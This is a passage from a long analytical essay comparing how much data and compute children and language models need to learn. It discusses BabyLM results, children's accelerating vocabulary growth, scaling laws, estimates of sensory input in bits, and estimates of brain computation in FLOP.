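Even with the cap, some models in the larger track were comparable to a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP. We can estimate $R_{\text{data}}$ roughly by setting the capability level at about 84% on BLiMP. The model needs up to 100 million words of distinct text and a billion exposures, counting repeats. An adult who reaches that level has met perhaps 200 million words, so the ratio is at most 5 by exposures, or 0.5 if the model's repeats don't count. The person probably reached the level years before adulthood, which would raise both ratios. If 30 million words were enough, the ratio by exposures would be about 33, still less than a thousandth of the 50,000 or more for an 18-year-old in the earlier table.

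The same models do much worse outside grammar. In 2025 they still scored below both Llama and people on GLUE. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, they stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace the extra training for GLUE with instructions in the model's input, but found that the small corpora didn't produce reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism needed for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Another team at the same workshop tested whether models notice when a speaker says too little, or something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but still far worse than children. So a hundred million words are enough for a model to learn most English grammar, but with current methods they aren't enough for it to learn to follow a new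 instruction, which an average five-year-old can do after fewer words.

The most successful teams changed the model's training task. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a sentence. The best 10-million-word entry on language tasks in 2025 more often hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. Every year, many teams gave the model easy text first, as one might with a child, but this mostly made little difference. In the 100-million-word track, no official 2025 entry beat GPT-BERT on the average language score. The best entry scored 58.4, and the best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0.

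A new track in 2025 let a model learn from a teacher, such as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The winning model wrote stories, and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winner stayed within the limit of 100 million words, but the teacher had been trained on trillions. Its scores pass on some of what it learned, so the result doesn't show what a learner can do from 100 million words alone. Children also learn from parents who have read and heard a great deal, so a comparison should treat teachers the same way for children and models.

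The organisers have since moved beyond English. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) covers a separate competition for Chinese. Other researchers use BabyLM models to study how people learn. Houghton and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on the 100-million-word corpus and found signs that the models store common phrases such as "pick up" as wholes, as people seem to. A phrase's frequency had a similar effect at all sizes, but the predictability of "up" after the verb had a less consistent effect in the small models.

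*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes BabyLM as a contest over specific tests of syntax, and BabyLM's results are also strongest on those tests. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from human-scale data, but not yet in ways that are plausible for a human mind.

### Children speed up and language models do not

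Using a single ratio also assumes that a learner's efficiency stays constant. In August 2026 Frank published evidence that it rises steeply in young children. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

The data are vocabulary checklists that parents of 1,841 children filled in at least three times between the ages of 8 and 36 months. The children were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Frank treats each word as a bucket and each hearing of it as a drop, and the child starts to say the word once the bucket is full. In the statistical version, the probability that child $i$ says word $j$ at age $t$ is

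$$P_{ij}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i(t) - \delta_j)}}, \qquad \theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\frac{t}{a_0} + \log H$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the word, $\xi_i$ the child's basic efficiency, $a_0$ a reference age of 18 months, and $H$ a constant for waking hours. If $\kappa$ is 1, every drop is the same size, and if it is larger, later drops are bigger. The odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to $t^{\kappa}$.

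Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of data. With a $\kappa$ of 10.6, the odds of saying a given word go up 21-fold between 18 months and two years, whereas they would go up by only a third if $\kappa$ were 1. A model with $\kappa$ fixed at 1 fitted the data much worse and predicted that children would learn many early words only in their teens.

Frank trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Frank tracked each word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it), because a language model has no age at which it starts saying a word, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the decline in surprisal as the data grew. The steepness of that curve is in the same units as $\kappa$, and it was close to 1 for most words. To check that this didn't depend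 on repeated passes through the same text, Frank also trained 180 separate models on amounts from half a million to 24 million words. Learning didn't accelerate in these models either, since each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the error that more data could still remove, whatever the starting amount.

Part of the children's acceleration may have little to do with learning from language. Parents report what a child says, which also depends on control of the tongue and lips, whereas the language models only had to predict words. The statistical model also counts time from birth. If useful listening began at six months, an exponent of 10.6 would fall to about 7 at 18 months, still far above 1. Frank suggests that memory and processing speed improve with age, and that children use the words and grammar they know to work out new ones. The study can't separate these causes, because it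 compares how well statistical models fit and doesn't change the children's experience.

If the result holds, the data ratio for learning one more word depends heavily on the child's age, and $R_{\text{data}}$ for vocabulary should grow with the size of the target vocabulary. The result may not apply to the largest models, because GPT-2 models of this size have no useful in-context learning, whereas a current model can often use an invented word correctly after seeing one definition.

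### How much data a larger network could save

Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. That is far fewer than the brain has synapses, so perhaps the models need so much text because they are too small. Patel calculates that increasing size alone could reduce the text needed by at most a factor of about ten, using the scaling law $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ for the loss $L$ of a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens.

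The first step is to find the best balance between size and data. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a network that is 1% larger gets about 1% less data. This lowers the size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, by about $\alpha$ percent and raises the data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, by about $\beta$ percent. At the best balance the two changes cancel:

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

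The size term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. Now make the network infinitely large, so that the size term disappears. The error stays the same if the data term grows to fill the space, which means the network can manage with a smaller amount of data, $D'$:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

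$A$, $B$ and $E$ drop out, so the saving is the same for a balanced model of any size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained Chinchilla, estimated $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28, which gives a saving of $1.82^{3.57}$, or about 8.5. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI corrected the estimates to about 0.348 and 0.366, which gives $2.05^{2.73}$, or about 7.1. Patel's figure of ten is therefore a little high. A network 20 times larger, which would take Patel's 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion synapses, would cut the data needed by a factor of only 4 to 5. The full saving of 8.5 would reduce even the smallest ratio in the table of current models from 25,000 to only about 3,000.

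The limit is higher for unbalanced models, which may include the networks in cars. Developers often train a small language model on far more text than the balance calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same law allows a saving of about 55-fold with the original constants and about 170-fold with the corrected ones. This would close a large part of the gap for such a model, but would still leave a factor of at least 150 between it and the 20-year-old reader.

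Applying the formula to brains is more doubtful. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to networks of up to about 16 billion parameters. If synapses are comparable to parameters, the brain is over 6,000 times larger. The formula also describes only learning by predicting the next token of mostly fresh text. It holds the error on that text constant, but nobody knows what error a person would have on the same text, so we can't place a person on the curve. Also, if Frank is right about children, no single value of $\beta$ describes them.

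Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". That is probably right, but how hard it would be to move machines to a better curve remains an open question. In a small example from BabyLM, ELC-BERT scored higher on BLiMP with 10 million words than the baseline did with 100 million. The change of method therefore reduced the data needed on that test by more than a factor of ten, a larger reduction than the formula gives for an infinitely large model. Some of the reduction came from better settings and more computation, because the organisers hadn't tuned the baseline carefully and the 2023 rules allowed unlimited passes through the text.

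## Counting sensory data in bits

Word counts leave out almost everything a child sees, hears and touches. A child who first hears the word "hot" while reaching for a cup of tea also learns from the steam and the adult's alarm. To include this sensory data, people usually count in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and eight bits make a byte.

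When data is counted in bits, a small child can take in more than the largest language models are trained on. The best-known version of this calculation is by Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to found AMI Labs.

### Four meanings of "bits of data"

People use "bits of data" for four quantities that can differ by a factor of a hundred million. In one second of high-definition video, the camera measures about two million pixels thirty times at 24 bits each, or about 1.5 billion bits of raw signal. A high-quality YouTube stream carries the same second in about 8 million bits, at the rate given in Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. This second quantity, the stored file size, is much smaller because software leaves out most of what repeats between frames, along with detail that viewers won't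 miss.

Information in the strict sense is what remains after removing everything predictable. An event that the best possible predictor expects with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a certain event carries none. Watching a parked car for another second adds almost no information. The information that the viewer retains is a separate quantity, which may be only about 10 bits per second.

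Text has the same ambiguity. A model with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens needs 16 bits to record which token comes next, because $2^{16}$ is 65,536. But English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per character, according to an estimate by Claude Shannon that Zheng and Meister (2024) use in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A four-character token then carries about 4 bits. Converting text tokens to bits therefore means choosing between 16 and 4 bits per token, and the choices for vision are much further apart.

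Bits also measure surprise rather than usefulness. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun points out that a model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible frame of video, and much of the detail in a frame isn't worth predicting anyway. For example, the exact pattern of raindrops on a windscreen carries many bits, but a learner driver is better off ignoring nearly all of them.

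### LeCun's four-year-old

LeCun gave his calculation in 2024 in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copies out a version that breaks down the second figure into a million nerve fibres per eye, two eyes, and 10 bytes per second for each fibre:

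$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ fibres} \times 10 \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

LeCun counted the machine's training data as 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. The child takes in about 58 times as many bytes, which LeCun rounds to 50.

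By 2026 the figure for vision had fallen tenfold and the figure for text had risen fivefold, which left them about equal. At a conference in Paris, LeCun put both all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about 10^14 bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The formula above gives 1.15 × 10^14 bytes for vision at a rate of 1 byte per second per fibre.

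Part of the increase in LeCun's text estimate may come from a change of unit. His new reading time is 400,000 years, only 2.4 times the old one. If the reading speed is the same, the number of bytes per word has doubled. That would happen if the old figure counted two bytes per token and the new one counted one byte per character.

In the 2024 interview, Lex Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain more than a byte of vision. LeCun agreed, but argued that redundancy is an advantage because a system that learns by prediction can only pick up patterns that recur, and visual data has many of them. That is a fair point about learning, but if vision is valuable for its structure, the number of bytes is a poor measure of its value. Playing the same hour of video twice doubles the bytes and teaches very little more, and a camera pointed at a blank wall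 produces as much raw signal as one pointed at a football match.

### A correction to the rate per fibre

The 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reworks LeCun's calculation for a 12-year-old. Its most important change is to the rate per fibre, which it takes from a guinea pig experiment in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006).

Koch and colleagues recorded electrical signals from guinea pig retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, while showing the retinas short films that imitated natural movement. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times, treated variation between repeats as noise, and subtracted it to leave the information about the film. The average rate was between 6 and 13 bits per second per cell, depending on the cell type. A guinea pig's 100,000 or so ganglion cells therefore send about 875,000 bits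 per second in total. A human eye has about ten times as many, so at the same rates it would send nearly 9 million bits per second.

LeCun's original figure of 10 bytes (80 bits) per second is several times too high by this measure. It exceeds even the 20 to 40 bits per second that Koch and colleagues calculate these cells could carry at their usual firing rates without noise. Zheng and Meister allow up to 100 bits per second for a fibre, but only under unusually strong stimulation. The 2026 rate of 1 byte (8 bits) per second is close to the measurements. Other experiments collected in *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gave rates from about 2 bits per second, for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots, to 21, for one group of guinea pig cells.

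The essay rounds Koch and colleagues' result to 10 bits per second per fibre, or 10 million for one eye. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so it multiplies by 1.2 rather than 2, which is a judgement and not a measurement. It allows 200 million waking seconds by age 12:

$$10 \times 10^6 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 300 terabytes. For the machine, the essay takes 40 trillion tokens, the top of the published range for open models, at 4 bits each:

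$$(4 \times 10^{13}) \times 4 = 1.6 \times 10^{14} \text{ bits}$$

The child has received 15 times as much data as the model. If we count each token as the 16 bits needed to store it, the ratio is about 4. If the corpus is 15 trillion tokens at 4 bits each, the ratio is 40.

However, the ratio of 15 is lopsided because the 4 bits per token exclude the redundancy in text, while the visual figure still includes much of the redundancy in vision. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as independent, so information shared by neighbouring cells is counted more than once. A child also sees the same bedroom every morning, which the essay acknowledges as a further redundancy it hasn't removed. Another fifteenfold reduction, to 800,000 bits per second, would eliminate the child's lead. A reduction of that size seems plausible, since the child spends most days in the same few rooms.

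### The same childhood in tokens

Patel also includes the senses, but counts them in tokens and gets the opposite result. By this count, a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, and a leading model takes in about a thousand times as many, or tens to hundreds of trillions. If the person and the model were equally skilled, $R_{\text{data}}$ would be about 1,000 by Patel's count and about 0.07 by the essay's.

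Patel doesn't explain how to turn sights and sounds into tokens, but we can estimate how many bits each token would represent. Eighteen years at 15 waking hours a day is about 350 million seconds, so 100 billion tokens would be about 280 per second. If the eyes send 12 million bits per second, each of those tokens represents more than 40,000 bits, compared with 4 bits for a text token in the essay's calculation. This ten-thousandfold difference is enough to reverse the conclusion.

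Gwern provides some support for Patel's scale. He calls the raw bitrate of the senses meaningless because most of the input is predictable, as when someone sits in a room staring at a screen. He says attempts to measure the content of images, video or sound usually come to the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At one image of 500 tokens per waking second, a 12-year-old would have seen 100 billion tokens, in line with Patel's estimate. Gwern adds that small models learn to handle images easily, and that in programs that generate images from text, the part that processes the text is often far larger than the part that produces the image.

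LeCun could reply that drawing a convincing picture is an easy test. His examples of what children learn from watching are gravity, motion and how objects behave, and he points out that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old does around the house. A program might need only a few hundred tokens to redraw a kitchen but far more to learn what happens when someone knocks over a bottle there.

*Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* gets a much larger count by starting from the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. It assumes 130 million cells, each sending 10 bits a second, and adds smaller amounts for the other senses. By age 30 this comes to nearly 159 petabytes. The post counts every five bytes as a token, because a token of text is about five characters, which gives almost 32,000 trillion tokens. Readers objected that most of this signal never leaves the eye. A more cautious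 estimate in the discussion assumes 10 million bits per second for vision and gets about 157 trillion tokens, about 200 times fewer.

None of these "tokens" corresponds to anything in the brain. In a model that processes images, a token usually represents a small square of the picture as a list of numbers, much as it would represent a word. Engineers choose the size of the squares. Halving their sides would quadruple the number of tokens without changing the picture, so anyone reporting a count of visual tokens needs to give the size of the squares and the number of images per second.

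### From a billion bits a second to ten

Zheng and Meister study how little of this input affects what a person does. They estimate that a cone, one of the cells that detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Yet people's actions carry only about 10 bits per second, a hundred million times less than the roughly one billion that the senses gather.

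The lower figure includes only information that matters to the task. An expert typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters, and at one bit per character that is 10 bits per second. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the measure as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second.

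Zheng and Meister find similar rates for perception and memory when they separate them from movement. A competitor who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or nearly 12 per second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising binary digits took in about 5. The fastest activities in their survey, such as recognising objects and reading, reach 30 to 50 bits per second.

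The data rate of the visual signal falls at several stages between the eye and the visual cortex. *The restless brain* estimates that 10,000 bits per second reach the cortex's input layer, where the brain begins to analyse the signal. The table gives the total for the same 12 years at each stage and compares it with the essay's 1.6 × 10^14 bits of text.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Share of the text corpus |
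|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 3.2 × 10^17 | 2,000 times |
| Both optic nerves, at 10 bytes per fibre | 160 million | 3.2 × 10^16 | 200 times |
| Both optic nerves, at the rate of Koch and colleagues | 12 million | 2.4 × 10^15 | 15 times |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 × 10^12 | 1/80 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10^9 | 1/80,000 |

The child receives more data than the text corpus contains when bits are counted at the optic nerve, but less when they are counted at the cortex. Even for the optic nerve, estimates differ. *The restless brain* gives only a million bits per second leaving the retina, about a tenth of Koch and colleagues' figure, and at that rate the child would receive roughly as much data as the corpus contains. No stage is obviously the right one to use. Data for a neural network normally means what arrives at its input, which suggests the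 optic nerve, but the retina is itself a network that has already discarded most of the signal.

### What blind and deafblind people learn

Patel argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens people receive can't be what makes them smart. Gwern makes the narrower claim that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

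Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks the brain does learn more efficiently than current methods, raised the same objection to the essay. He suggested adding blind and deafblind people to its tables. He recalled, without checking, that vision makes up over 99% of the data going to the brain, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%. If those figures are right, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about a seventh as many bits as the text corpus contains, and a deafblind 12-year-old at most about a thirteenth.

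The essay, however, guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together double the total, which would mean they supply as much data as vision. A blind child would then still have received about 15 times as much data as the text corpus contains, and the objection would be much weaker. The count that starts from the sense organs is closer to Byrnes's estimate, with touch at about 3% of vision and hearing at about 0.1%. All three estimates are rough, so the objection is hard to quantify until somebody measures the other senses as carefully as Koch and colleagues measured the retina.

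A blind child also handles objects, moves around a room and talks to people who can see. LeCun holds that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though a simulated one could do, and such grounding doesn't require sight. The evidence from blindness therefore counts strongly against the idea that a child needs a petabyte of visual data, but only weakly against the idea that a child needs experience of the world beyond language. Sighted children may well learn from vision what blind children learn by touch and conversation.

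The objection helps determine $S_{\text{data}}(C)$. A blind person's sensory intake is enough to reach a level such as passing a verbal test of general reasoning, so counting a sighted person's full visual stream overstates what the skill requires. Parking a car requires vision, so the total for that skill should include visual data.

### Pictures and video on the machine's side

Byrnes also objected that all these ratios compare a child's vision with a model's text, even though leading models also train on images. He didn't know how many bytes the images would add but guessed it was a lot. Leaving them out makes the model's total too small, the same problem that comes from leaving out a child's senses.

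Machines could easily get as much footage as a child sees. LeCun notes in his written version that people upload about 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. At 8 million bits per second, that much video would take up about 58 terabytes, nearly three times the 20 terabytes of text in his 2024 comparison. Adding one four-year-old's worth of video would nearly quadruple the machine's total by file size without adding any words.

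Counting hours of footage avoids the dispute about nerve fibres. Dreamer 4, a system described in the essay, used 2,500 hours of recorded play to learn to predict what happens in the computer game Minecraft. That is less than a sixth of a four-year-old's waking life. The system then practised only within its own predictions, and could find diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of decisions. But an hour of Minecraft is much less varied than an hour in a kitchen, and the system learned about only one game.

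### Information that the learner retains

The bits a learner retains are a separate quantity from the bits it receives. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would have about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. At 50 bits per second, the highest rate in their survey, the total would be about 20 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's synapses can store about 50 terabytes, so the brain could store what it learns very inefficiently and still have room.

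One objection is that people also learn without noticing. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. The kittens had seen lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that range perfectly amounts to learning $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. This shows that a large change in the brain can reflect very little information, but it covers only one simple property of what the kittens saw. Learning to recognise thousands of faces and objects must take more information. Zheng and Meister accept that a faster unconscious route is possible in principle, though they know of no convincing proposal for one.

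In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information each stage of training can supply to a language model. In pretraining, each token can supply at most 16 bits, falling to about 3 bits once the model predicts well and the next token is less surprising. As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and that it trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token. That total capacity is about 1,000 times Zheng and Meister's limit for a human lifetime, but it is only an upper limit on what the model has learned.

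The yield is far lower in reinforcement learning, the later stage of practice on problems with checkable answers. If the model learns only whether it succeeded, and it succeeds with probability $p$, each attempt supplies

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

The expected information from a pass/fail result peaks at 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and falls to 0.08 bits at a 99% success rate. An attempt at a hard problem can also be very long. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long tasks, and less than 1 bit per million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour or two.

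Ord warns against reading too much into these numbers, which are upper limits that a model may not reach in either kind of training. A single bit that records whether a program works can also be more useful than the many bits that record the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord suspects that the low yield limits how broadly a model learns in this stage more than how well it does on the tasks it practises.

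The one-bit limit comes from the feedback, so it would apply equally to a person. A student who hears only that she passed a two-hour exam gets at most one bit from the result. Students usually get more, because a teacher can mark the line where a proof went wrong. Ord suggests that partial credit could help models in a similar way, but doubts that they could extract more than a few useful bits from each score.

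## Counting training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic done during learning, so it increases each time a learner goes over the same experience, while a count of distinct words or bits stays the same. Developers could report a model's total quite precisely, though most keep it secret. A person's total depends on how we translate nerve cell activity into arithmetic, and reasonable translations differ by a factor of at least ten thousand.

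### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate for a language model is

$$F \approx 6ND$$

where $F$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed, counting repeats.

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards from the error. It uses one multiplication and one addition to calculate how the error would change if the parameter changed, and another pair to pass the error signal back to the previous layer. These two steps take 4 more FLOP in total. Adjusting the parameter adds almost nothing, because the program does it once per batch, and a batch often contains millions of tokens.

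Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI lists the same figure, and rates it as high-precision because Meta published both inputs.

When a developer publishes the hardware instead, training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the share of peak speed they actually achieve. Epoch AI assumes a share of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s each would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at peak speed, but between 4 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 at the assumed shares for pretraining. Using peak speed alone would therefore overstate the total by a factor of about three to seven.

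### What the rule leaves out

For a sparse model such as the Switch Transformer, $N$ should be the number of parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if $N$ counts only the parameters in use and 6 × 10^25 FLOP if it counts all of them. The second figure is 18 times too high and would put the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when it is well below.

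In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on tokens it generates, which are not in any dataset. Generating an attempt takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes another 6. At 12,000 tokens per attempt, roughly what the first DeepSeek-R1 used on a competition problem, a model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP per attempt. About 900 million attempts would take as much compute as all of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

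Reinforcement learning can have a large effect on a model's skill, but Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't affect pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting text. According to a Chinese press account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of capability that Anthropic uses. If someone counted only o3's pretraining compute, much of its skill would seem to have taken no compute.

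Synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another, also takes compute that the rule doesn't count. Suppose a teacher with 405 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion. Generating the tokens takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Applied to the student, the rule leaves out 94% of the combined compute, even before adding the teacher's own training.

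It is harder to decide whether to count failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean the compute used in the final run. By that measure, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, although it probably used more once experiments are included. A run that crashed and restarted surely belongs in the model's total. Experiments that improved the training method are more like the evolution of the brain, so anyone who leaves evolution out of the human total has a good reason to leave out these experiments too.

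Even a complete FLOP total may not show whether the chips worked with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An operation on either counts as one FLOP, though chips usually do twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. Vladimir Nesov, who makes his own estimates of training runs, puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

### Estimates for the newest models

In July 2026, Epoch AI identified the largest known training run as that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It estimated that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 13 times the figure for Llama. Epoch AI says the estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that such indirect estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30. Almost all leading models of the past year have no estimate.

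Outsiders have probably overestimated training compute for at least one company. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them much less. Anthropic clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because McCandlish had said only "most". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had speculated that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP.

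机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have raised capability so fast that a training run's total FLOP is now a poor guide to the model's capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP. If so, $S_{\text{compute}}(C)$ for machines is falling quickly, and any ratio between it and the human figure needs a date as well as a named model.

When a developer publishes neither token counts nor hardware details, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. In a check on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for tracking an industry, but the method assumes that the model turned compute into skill about as efficiently as other models did, so its estimates can't be used to compare learning efficiency.

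### Translating a brain into FLOP

The brain performs no floating-point operations. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, therefore asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary on the website of the funder, Open Philanthropy, compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can work out a number of bricks that would be enough, though it isn't the smallest such number. There is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge "equals".

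Most of the weight rests on what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals between nerve cells. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other neurons through synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each one gives

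$$(10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Modeling whether each neuron fires also takes compute. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, the total falls in the same range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The range is meant to cover learning too, although Open Philanthropy's summary describes learning as a significant source of uncertainty. Chemical signals and other slower processes may matter to the brain, but Carlsmith's best guess is that they would add little to the compute estimate.

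The functional method starts with a part of the brain that computers can imitate, and scales up. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

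An estimate based on the visual cortex is much lower. An efficient image classifier uses 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten pictures per second that people can recognise. The primary visual cortex has 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons, so if it did only what the classifier does, the whole brain would need about 10^12 FLOP/s. But the primary visual cortex clearly does much more, and the classifier doesn't fully match people even at naming pictures.

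The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling on how much the brain could compute. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and at body temperature 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Nothing suggests that the brain comes close to this rate. The remaining method, based on how much information brain cells pass to each other, is covered only briefly.

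Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* found an even wider range in the literature, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Some of the high figures are estimates of the compute needed to emulate a brain in fine biological detail, rather than to match its performance.

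### Why Byrnes goes low and others go high

Steven Byrnes thinks 10^14 FLOP/s, about the speed of one gaming graphics card, is a very conservative upper bound. This is partly because he reads the same biology differently, assuming 10^14 synapses rather than 10^15, a firing rate nearer to 0.1 per second, and one FLOP per spike. On one proposed account, a neuron's branches compute little more than ANDs and ORs, which would take even less compute.

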